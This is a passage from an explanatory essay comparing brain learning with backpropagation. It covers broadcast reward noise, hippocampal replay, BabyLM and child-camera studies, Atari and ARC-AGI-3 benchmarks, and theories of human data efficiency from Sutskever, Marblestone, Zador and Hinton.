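To estimate the effect of neuron i, multiply the change in reward by that neuron's variation and divide by s²:

estimate for neuron i = gᵢ + Σⱼ gⱼ ξⱼ ξᵢ / s² (summed over all the other neurons)

The first term is the correct answer. Each of the other neurons adds +gⱼ or −gⱼ at random. These additions average to zero over many trials, but they do not cancel on a single trial. If all the effects have size g, the noise typically has size g√(N − 1), while the signal has size g.

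| Neurons | Noise on one trial, relative to the signal | Trials needed to reduce the noise to the size of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 101 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

At one trial per second, the last row would take almost 12 days without a break, and the estimates would still contain as much noise as signal. Subtracting the expected reward doesn't reduce this noise, which comes from the other neurons. If synapses rather than neurons varied independently, N would be the number of synapses, which is far larger.

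A network can learn before it has an accurate estimate by taking very small steps and letting the noise average out, but progress is then slow. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the best step size gives about 1/N as much improvement per trial as the exact gradient. Backpropagation avoids this problem because it calculates each neuron's effect from the weights instead of inferring it from the reward.

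How well a broadcast reward works depends largely on how many independently varying neurons affect the outcome. It could work well for choosing between a few familiar actions, or where the brain restricts variation and learning to a small group of neurons. It is much less plausible as the only teaching signal for a large network that has to form new representations in many layers at once. The neuron-specific signals in the MIT mice are some evidence that the cortex does not rely on a broadcast reward alone.

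A single external reward could also produce many different learning signals inside the brain. AI systems that learn from rewards commonly use backpropagation to convert the outcome of an action into a different change for each weight. It remains uncertain which action earned the reward, but the random activity of hidden neurons no longer adds to that uncertainty. The brain could similarly combine dopamine with detailed feedback, so evidence that dopamine controls plasticity does not count against gradient-like learning.

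### Fast storage and replay in the hippocampus

An animal that has met a predator once should remember where. A slow learning rule is poorly suited to this, and a fast one can damage older knowledge stored in the same connections. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995, the hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly, and the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common.

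BTSP is a natural candidate for the fast part. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* describes how BTSP could store a memory in one attempt, using synapses with only two possible strengths, and later recall it from its content. In this model the signals that trigger plateaus arrive at random, which is acceptable for storage because almost any group of neurons can represent an experience, provided a reminder activates the same group again. Random signals are not enough for credit assignment, which has to change the particular neurons that affect the error.

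Some evidence suggests that the choice of neurons is not entirely random even in the hippocampus. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* found that silent neurons acquired place fields abruptly, after an average of about 23 laps, although they had been active at that location on only about one of those laps. Plateaus in CA1 depend partly on input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area. Jang and colleagues note that this input can carry cues that predict reward, which would explain why unusually many place cells represent rewarded locations.

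Replay could pass the stored experiences to the neocortex. During rest and sleep, hippocampal neurons that fired one after another during an experience often fire again in the same order, many times faster. According to the complementary learning theory, replay gives the neocortex more chances to learn from old experiences while it learns from new ones.

A network with two inputs and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why that could help. In experience A, both inputs are 1 and the output should be 2. In experience B, only the first input is 1 and the output should be 0. Each learning step follows the gradient just far enough to correct the current output.

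| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After learning B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Replay of A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B again | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Another replay of A, then B | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |

Learning B undoes half of what the network had learned about A. If the network alternates between the two, the error on A halves each time and the weights approach 0 and 2, which are right for both. Replay changes the data but not the learning rule. Engineers do much the same when they shuffle training examples or store old experiences and mix them with new ones.

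Even a complete account of how cortical synapses change would not explain which experiences the hippocampus keeps or when it replays them, which are also part of how the brain learns. Evidence that animals remember single events therefore doesn't show that their cortex has a better substitute for backpropagation. Quanta Magazine reports that Magee and others are investigating whether BTSP also helps consolidate memories.

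### Does fast plasticity replace gradient-like learning?

BTSP differs from backpropagation in the size of its changes. A gradient gives the best direction for a very small step, but a large step in that direction can increase the loss. In the original two-weight chain, the updates are 2 for w₁ and 0.5 for w₂. Applying them in full would raise both weights to 2.5 and the output to 6.25, far beyond the target of 2. The loss would rise from 0.5 to about 9. A brain that made BTSP-sized changes throughout a deep network would need some way to prevent such overshooting.

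The trigger for the plateaus matters more than their size. If plateaus occur mainly in neurons whose extra activity would reduce an error, they could act as a neuron-specific teaching signal, as in the BTSP networks that Galloni and colleagues trained. If they instead occur at surprising or rewarding moments in whichever neurons are receptive, they help store what happened but don't indicate which neurons should change to improve behaviour. An experiment with a brain-computer interface could distinguish these possibilities, because the experimenter would know whether each plateau occurred in a neuron that helped or hindered the task.

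O'Reilly thinks the brain uses both kinds of learning. Slow error-driven plasticity would build general representations in the many layers of the cortex, and BTSP would quickly adjust the output neurons that read them. Used this way, BTSP would avoid much of the credit assignment problem, because the last connections in a network can learn without information from later layers. There is also evidence that BTSP in CA1 is generally transient, which fits temporary adjustment better than gradually building knowledge.

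The proposal is plausible for CA1, but less clearly so for the neocortex. Layer 5 contains the main output neurons of each cortical area, but the output of the primary visual cortex passes through many other neurons before it affects behaviour, so whether a change there is useful would again depend on later connections. O'Reilly suggests that signals about movement could reach these neurons through the thalamus and guide their plasticity, but he acknowledges that the source of the teaching signal is still unclear.

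## How much data people and machines need

Experiments on synapses show how they change, but not how much experience a whole brain needs to learn. People seem to need far less than AI systems, but the size of this gap varies greatly with the task, what counts as experience, and how much the learner already knew.

### Words heard and words read

Children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year, including speech they only overhear, according to the estimate used in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). That adds up to between 24 million and 84 million words by age 12, which the paper rounds up to 100 million.

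Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token of English averages about three quarters of a word. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, which it released in 2025 with weights that anyone can download, on about 36 trillion tokens. That is equivalent to about 27 trillion words:

27,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 270,000

The models are therefore trained on about 270,000 words for every word a 12-year-old has heard. Warstadt and colleagues put the usual gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but they had earlier models in mind, and developers have since used more data.

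This ratio shows how much data each learner received, which may be far more than it needed. Qwen3's data covered more than a hundred languages as well as mathematics and program code, which is more than any 12-year-old knows. Developers also keep adding text as long as it improves the model, even after it writes as well as a child. A fairer test is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and measure what it learns.

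### The BabyLM Challenge

Researchers have run such a test every year since 2023 in a competition called the BabyLM Challenge. Its Strict track allows 100 million words of training text, and its Strict-Small track allows 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. Since 2025, a model may read at most ten times its track's word limit in total, including repeated text.

One of the tests, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But they fell short of Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tests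 of language understanding. This suggests that models can learn much of basic grammar from about as many words as a child hears, and that understanding is harder to learn from so little text.

The 2025 results also show how much can change without a new learning rule. The table gives average scores on the language tasks.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, which predicts the next word | 49.1 | 55.4 |
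| GPT-BERT, which also fills in hidden words | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning entry for language tasks in 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT, which won in 2024 and served as a baseline in 2025, did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. Both were trained with backpropagation, so GPT-BERT's different architecture and objective more than made up for having a tenth of the text. The comparison probably overstates GPT-BERT's advantage somewhat, because Charpentier and colleagues describe GPT-2 as a naive baseline and may not have tuned it as carefully.

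The 2025 winner on 10 million words chose which words to hide based on how hard they were for the model to predict. The winner on 100 million words used a diffusion objective, in which the model learns to restore text with varying amounts hidden. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which presents easy text before hard text, as a child might encounter it, but this rarely gave consistent gains.

The latest figures for 2026 come from the public leaderboard of 8 September. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their model led the 10-million-word track with an overall score of 42.25. An automated research system developed the model. In the last stage of training, the system hid more of the nearby clues to a missing word, so the model had to use information from earlier in the text. This raised the score by only 0.23 points over the team's previous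 model.

The overall score isn't comparable with those in the table because it also includes how well a model predicts human reading times and whether it learns words in the same order as children. The individual tests are more informative. The ten models that Yang and colleagues compared scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, where guessing gets 50%. On everyday physical reasoning they scored 36% to 41%, where guessing gets 37.5%. A child who has heard 10 million words knows a good deal about what happens to a cup pushed off a table, but didn't learn most of it from language.

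In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) question how closely these models resemble children in other ways. A child hears each sentence once, whereas most of the models were trained on the same text several times. The text also often differs from what children hear, and only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training words were speech addressed to children. Training on more realistic text did not consistently improve the models' grammar. Bazin and colleagues infer that models and children compute differently, which seems right, but the difference need not lie in the learning rule.

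The objection to repeated reading is less clear-cut. Warstadt and colleagues defend it partly by citing memory replay. If the brain replays a conversation during sleep, the number of words a child hears also understates the number the child's cortex learns from.

### More learning from the same text

AI developers have mostly tried to save computing time rather than text. That is changing, because the computing used for training grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examined how well a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing. It used 200 million tokens of web text (about 150 million words), which is close to the larger BabyLM limit.

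Reading the text repeatedly helped at first. After too many passes, the model fitted the training text too closely and did worse on new text. Making the model larger eventually caused the same problem. The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small and so discourages memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that setting, loss on new text fell steadily as the models grew:

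loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives a loss of 3.60 for a model with 300 million parameters and 3.47 for one with 1.4 billion. Even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token is about 3.2%.

Kim and colleagues got better results with an ensemble. They trained several networks on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaged the networks' predictions. Three networks of 300 million parameters together reached a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single network of any size. With optimal settings and an unlimited number of networks, the predicted loss was 3.27. One explanation is that each network learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text.

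The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result of combining larger networks with larger ensembles. That figure compares extrapolations to infinite computing power, so nobody will achieve exactly this saving. But much of the benefit was available at a practical size, since a single 300-million-parameter network trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. In another test, which continued training an existing model on mathematical text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens outperformed standard training on 73 billion.

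All these gains came with ordinary backpropagation. A fivefold saving is small compared with a ratio of 270,000, and savings from different methods may overlap instead of multiplying. Still, it is hard to say how much data backpropagation needs when using well-known techniques more heavily than usual can change the answer severalfold.

### Learning words through a child's eyes

For vision, researchers can train a network on some of what a particular child saw. The SAYCam collection contains 478 hours of video from cameras that three infants wore for about two hours a week, from roughly 6 to 32 months of age (*BabyVLM-V2*, 2025).

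In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of these recordings from one child. Each time a caregiver spoke in the recordings, training adjusted the network's weights so that its representation of the words became more similar to that of the current video frame and less similar to those of other frames. When tested with a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

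If the child was awake for 11 hours a day, 61 hours is about 1% of the child's waking time over the period. So a general-purpose network trained with backpropagation learned to link common nouns to objects from no more experience than a child has. But it needed repetition, since models of this kind go through the shuffled recordings hundreds of times.

The test was also easier than the task a child faces. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports that all the pictures in the standard test set come from the same child's recordings and cover just 26 categories. A toddler who knows "ball" can usually recognise one in a stranger's house. Later work used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data and to include all three children, according to *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric* (2025). Even so, *EgoBabyVLM*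 (2026) describes the robustness and generality of this kind of learning as an open question.

Norman, Lake and Ren (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, made the training more like a child's experience. Their network goes through the video once, in its original order, but stores some past images and words and mixes them with new ones. It still learns from some moments more than once, as with replay in the hippocampus. The network did better than other methods that learn from a continuous stream, and came much closer to matching a network trained on shuffled data.

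### What a word count leaves out

Children learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. He assumes 16,000 waking hours and 2 million fibres in the optic nerves, each carrying about one byte per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At about four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Measured in bytes, the child and the model have received about the same amount of data, so the 270,000-fold gap disappears.

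But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. What a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next, while each new sentence usually adds something. Children who are born blind also learn to talk, so vision can't explain most of the difference in language. Vision could explain much more of the difference in physical common sense, where the BabyLM models scored close to chance. The competition has not yet shown a benefit from adding images to a small amount of text, but few teams have tried. Charpentier and colleagues report that such models remain difficult to train.

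Evolution had also shaped the child's brain before the child heard anything. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold at most 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, but enough to specify patterns of wiring, learning rules and objectives. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks the objectives matter most, while Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suspects that people also have a better way of generalising. We can't sensibly convert this inheritance into a number of training examples, so comparing a newborn to a network with random weights always leaves out some of what evolution contributed.

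Children also influence what they experience. They look at what interests them, pick things up and ask questions, and adults often name whatever the child is looking at. Bazin and colleagues note that words from a television are unlikely to help as much as words from a parent who is also pointing. A child's 100 million words may therefore be more useful for learning than the same amount of fixed text.

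In 2025, BabyLM tested a simple form of teaching, in which a larger language model gave feedback on what a small one wrote. The best entry scored 54.4 on the language tasks, well below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT scored without a teacher. Scoring a model's stories is a crude substitute for conversation, so this doesn't show that teaching is useless to children. But researchers who use interaction to explain the gap are still mostly assuming that it helps.

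### Atari games

Games once provided striking evidence that machines learn more slowly than people. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network, which learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. It practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days. The professional tester it was compared with practised each game for about two hours, so the network had about 450 times as much practice.

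In 2021, Ye and colleagues largely closed that gap with EfficientZero. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was above the human level, though it still did much worse than people on some of the games. It performed about as well as the deep Q-network while using roughly 500 times less data. It learned to predict what would happen in the game, planned with those predictions, and trained many times on stored experience. Both systems used backpropagation to compute gradients, so the early gap was weak evidence about the learning rule.

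The human players also had a head start, because an adult who sees a ladder, a key and a row of spikes already has a good idea of what to do. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps by changing the appearance of a simple game so that players could no longer rely on it. The time people needed to finish the game rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20. A network that starts with random weights has to learn what objects are and how to play at the same time.

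### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that avoids some of these problems. It consists of puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells, without words, numbers or familiar pictures. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, and then use what they have learned on harder levels.

The score depends on the number of actions. If people need h actions to complete a level and the AI system needs a, its score for the level is:

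(h / a)²

| Actions, compared with people | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| The same number | 100% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Five times as many | 4% |

The foundation stops a system that takes five times as many actions as people do. A system earns a small, capped bonus for needing fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%.

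Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. The human number h is roughly the median among the people who finished the level.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% in two different setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the program that passes information between the game and the model. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets long.

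| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory helped far more than extra reasoning did. OpenAI had already seen this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score tripled when it retained its reasoning and condensed its history, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

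The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person doesn't forget their unwritten thoughts after every move. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI.

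The result is a limited measure of sample efficiency. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the rules don't penalize thinking, so a system can consider many possibilities before each move. Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000 in computing. The games are also predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of what people have to learn.

Previous training could also affect the results. The foundation believes that leading models had trained on a lot of material resembling its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning without being told it. ARC-AGI-3 makes such preparation harder because its private games are deliberately different from the public ones, but a developer could still train a model on many other unfamiliar puzzle games.

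### Learning inside a prompt

Astra learned each game as it played, without changing the weights that backpropagation had set. Its activity adapted to the record of its own moves and reasoning, just as a language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. This is called in-context learning.

One simple mechanism is the induction head, a part of the network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came next. If "Smith" follows the made-up name "Zorbin" just once in a prompt, the induction head predicts "Smith" the next time "Zorbin" appears.

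Language models need a lot of data before they can learn from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that induction heads, which support this ability, appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The larger BabyLM track allows 1 billion words, including repetition, and the organisers found that the models could not learn reliably from prompts. Children can pick up a new word from a few uses after hearing only millions of words. If people have a large advantage in sample efficiency, it is that they need less experience before they can learn quickly.

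A fair comparison should therefore match learners by how much they already know.

| Prior learning | Person | Machine | Who needed less experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Child learning a first language | Language model trained from random weights | The child, by a large but uncertain factor |
| Unequal | Adult learning an Atari game | Deep Q-network with random weights | The adult, by a factor of over 450 |
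| Extensive | Adult learning an ARC-AGI-3 game | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, by a factor of about 2 |

Learning a new puzzle doesn't always require large-scale training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that networks with only 7 million parameters and no previous training on other data got competitive scores on the ARC Prize Foundation's earlier puzzles. However, these networks can do little besides solve such puzzles.

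What a model learns inside a prompt also disappears when the prompt is gone, unless someone saves it or trains the weights on it. A person who works out a game today will probably still know some of it next month, and may play other games better as a result. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, because every attempt is a first encounter. A better comparison would let people and models play a long series of related games over several weeks, clear the model's prompt between sessions, and measure how many fewer actions each needs as the series goes on.

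## Competing explanations of human data efficiency

Adults can draw on decades of experience when they try a new puzzle game, but children learn a first language without it, from far fewer words than a language model needs. People may have a better learning principle, better objectives, more useful innate structure, or many more connections in which to store what they learn. These explanations can all be partly true. Only the first would suggest that the brain has a better learning rule than backpropagation, and it wouldn't prove it.

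### A better learning principle

In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever argued that people learn from less data because they use a better learning principle. He said today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice. He and Patel both expected a second student, who does very well after only 100 hours, to have the better career.

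Sutskever considered whether evolution could explain human data efficiency. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with excellent assumptions about both. That could help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that if people learn even these quickly and reliably, they may have "just better machine learning, period".

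This is a good argument against innate knowledge of mathematics. It doesn't exclude innate biases that help with many subjects, mathematics among them. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, gives a useful example in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the following formula also produces those four numbers, for n = 1 to 4:

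2n + (4/3)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

A number sequence can fit two rules equally well, a simple one that gives 10 as the next number and a more complicated one that gives 42. Anyone who answers 10 therefore has a bias toward simple rules. The same bias would have helped an ancestor follow an animal's tracks, so evolution could have favoured it even if no ancestor ever saw a number sequence. A tendency to look for causes, or to copy skilled people, could apply just as widely.

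Zador also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which every learning algorithm does badly on some possible distribution of data. "Better machine learning" must therefore include assumptions that suit the world people live in. Those assumptions could be in the learning rule, the objective or the wiring, and we can't tell which from the fact that people can learn algebra.

There are other reasons programming may be easier for people than its novelty suggests. A 15-year-old beginner has already spent years learning to speak, plan and follow instructions. People designed programming languages for human use, and teachers have had time to find out which explanations work. Sutskever's comparison of two students isn't clear evidence that a learning rule explains human data efficiency either. Both students have human brains, so they presumably share a learning rule, yet one needs far less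 practice.

Sutskever said he had opinions about what the principle is but could not discuss them freely, so outsiders cannot test them. Prospective configuration is a published candidate, though the evidence for its advantages comes from very small networks. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* gives a reason to doubt that a radically different method exists, since gradient descent may be uniquely efficient at searching a huge space of possible weights. If so, the brain's advantage would more likely come from the assumptions it brings to the search.

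Sutskever thinks the objective partly explains human data efficiency. In his view, a teenage driver improves without a teacher because people have a robust value function, an internal estimate of how well things are going before the final outcome is known. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. Sutskever suggested that evolution hardcoded part of the human value function through emotions.

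### Better objectives

In a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training objectives. A language model usually starts with one simple objective, predicting the next token. Evolution may have given the brain many objectives, which train different areas at different ages.

Marblestone relies on a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into two interacting subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and starts with very little knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed from birth. It produces reflexes and the reward signals that train the learning subsystem.

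A fixed system cannot contain concepts that a person learns later. For example, Marblestone would feel ashamed if he misdescribed a famous scientist's theory on a podcast, but an innate response to podcasts could not have evolved. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors connect learned concepts to innate responses. Each one learns to predict a particular response of the steering subsystem from activity in the learning subsystem.

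Patel's *Adam Marblestone* uses the example of a spider. The superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old visual area, detects something small and dark moving quickly toward the body, and the person flinches. A Thought Assessor then learns which concepts were active shortly before the flinch.

Suppose it has two inputs, one active when the person thinks of a spider and one active in the kitchen. It adds up its weighted inputs to predict a flinch, which counts as 1. After each event, the weight of every active input changes by half the difference between the flinch and the prediction.

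| Event | Flinch | Prediction | Spider weight afterwards | Kitchen weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen without a spider | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Spider in the kitchen | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Kitchen without a spider | 0 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

If these events continue, the weights approach 1 for the spider and 0 for the kitchen. If someone then says, "There's a spider on your back," the words activate the spider concept, and the Thought Assessor predicts a flinch although nothing has moved. The steering subsystem can use that prediction as a warning or a penalty. An innate signal is now linked to a learned concept, and the genome did not have to specify which neuron would represent spiders.

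The Thought Assessor can learn this without backpropagation, because it compares its output directly with the flinch. But the cortex must already have formed the concept of a spider. Forming that concept is the difficult credit assignment problem, which Byrnes's division leaves to the learning subsystem. Marblestone told Patel that the cortex might use "crappy versions of backprop" through a few layers. On that view, people could learn from less data than AI systems even with a worse learning rule.

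Some evidence supports parts of the theory. According to Marblestone's essay, Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types. Innate circuits probably need many specialised cell types, while a general learning system can repeat a few. However, these areas also control functions such as hunger and body temperature, which could require specialised cells even if the areas don't train the cortex.

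Songbirds provide a more direct example. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal how well each note matches the memory, but these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. The bird therefore has an objective that depends on something it learned, and it can switch that objective off. In fruit flies, about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send signals to different compartments of the brain's associative learning centre.

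Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published a computer model in 2012 that shows how a simple innate cue could lead to a complex concept. The model starts with a detector for events in which one object moves another. The object causing the movement is probably a hand, so the detector provides labels for learning to recognise hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so the model can then use hands to learn to tell where someone is looking.

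The Thought Assessors remain speculative. Byrnes suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in and around the striatum, but nobody has mapped such a system. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and doubts that researchers could test it efficiently without much better maps of the brain.

It is also unclear how much data these signals would save. They could direct a child's attention to faces and voices, making more of the child's experience useful. They could also provide feedback long before an action's final outcome. Both seem helpful for social learning but less directly connected to grammar or algebra. Marblestone acknowledges that language models learn language without social instincts. But GPT-BERT's results in the BabyLM Challenge suggest that changing the objective, together with the architecture, can help more than training on ten times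 as much text.

### Innate structure and the size of the genome

Zador makes a different argument, based on evolution, that most animal behaviour is innate rather than the result of clever learning of any kind. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born able to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse digs its own species' type even when raised by a foster mother of the other species. If two species reach the same adult ability, one born with 98% of it will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up.

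Learning can then fill in an innate framework. Young rats begin to form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, but the map's contents depend on where they go. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first encounter them, but still have to learn which face belongs to whom.

The genome limits how detailed such a framework can be. Specifying which of the brain's 86 billion neurons a synapse should connect to takes about 36 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses that adds up to:

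36 × 10¹⁴ = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome holds 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. Specifying every connection in the brain individually would take about 600,000 times as many bits, so the genome can hold only rules for wiring. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

A short rule can describe many connections. A convolutional network might apply the same nine weights at each of 40,000 positions in an image, so nine numbers determine 360,000 connections. A brain couldn't keep all those synapses equal as it learned, but it could start with a similar pattern.

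The bottleneck could even improve learning. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) models evolution as an outer loop that adjusts a small genome, and learning during a lifetime as an inner loop that starts from the circuits the genome encodes. The small genome can't store every detail of a solution, so it has to encode simple, reusable circuits that can adapt when the environment changes. If evolution worked this way, it would have favoured general-purpose biases, which Sutskever's argument doesn't exclude.

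The brain's mature circuits may also be simpler than they look. KIOS's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026) describes how Ben Cowley and colleagues compressed a model of neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, from 60 million variables to 10,000 with little loss of performance. But they used recordings from brains that had already developed, so the result doesn't show that a genome could specify those circuits without experience.

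Zador's argument is most convincing for animals that learn little. He calls humans an outlier because they may spend more time learning than any other animal. The gap in data efficiency concerns what people learn during that time.

### Untrained networks that resemble the visual cortex

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (November 2025) examined how far architecture alone can make a network resemble the brain. According to SciTechDaily, they built dozens of untrained convolutional networks, fully connected networks, and transformers (the architecture behind most language models), and compared the networks' responses to images with brain activity in people and other primates. Adding more units barely affected the match for transformers and fully connected networks, but it improved the match for convolutional networks until they rivalled conventional trained systems.

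ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that the networks' fit to brain data dropped when the researchers removed either the local connections or the nonlinear functions, which suggests that specific parts of the architecture are responsible for the fit. But the researchers also fitted a weighted sum of each network's activity to the brain data, and a wide network provides many features for that sum.

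Researchers disagree about how well untrained networks match the later visual areas. Farahat (2025) found that convolutional networks with random weights predict responses well in early but not late visual cortex. In 2020, *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled* reported that an untrained network matched the inferior temporal cortex, a late area involved in recognising objects, better than trained ones did. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* that nine architectures all matched that area well once trained and fitted to brain data. Architecture therefore seems to account for much of the similarity in early areas, while training may matter more in later ones.

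A close match to the brain would not show that a network can recognize images. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that an untrained network resembled the primary visual cortex more closely than one trained with backpropagation. Yet the untrained network classified only 10% of test images correctly, compared with 75% for the trained one. Comparisons with the inferior temporal cortex couldn't distinguish among networks with accuracies from 10% to 75%.

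Bonner told SciTechDaily that brain-like architectures put AI systems at "a very advantageous starting point". That is plausible, but the comparison with brain activity didn't test it, because the networks were untrained. The ImageNet experiment by Bartunov and colleagues provides more direct evidence. A convolutional network trained with backpropagation learned more from the same images than a network that didn't share weights across the image. But that advantage came from weight sharing, which a brain probably can't do.

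### Hinton's reversal

Hinton used to think that making artificial networks more like brains would improve them, but in 2023 he told interviewers that he had suddenly changed his mind about how AI compares with people. Hamilton (2023) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* that Hinton compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with the 500 billion to a trillion he attributed to the technology behind ChatGPT. He said GPT-4 nevertheless knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, so perhaps it had a "much better learning algorithm". Digital Scholarship quotes a similar answer he gave the journalist Scott Pelley, that AI has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

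He maintained this position in a 2024 lecture, saying that he had stopped believing "that if you make them more like brains, they'll get better", according to Analytics India Magazine. In January 2025, in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong*, he said that early critics who thought a network needed a lot of innate structure to learn complicated things "were wrong". Large language models support his view, since they start with random weights. But they need enormous amounts of data, so their success doesn't tell us whether innate structure would reduce the amount needed.

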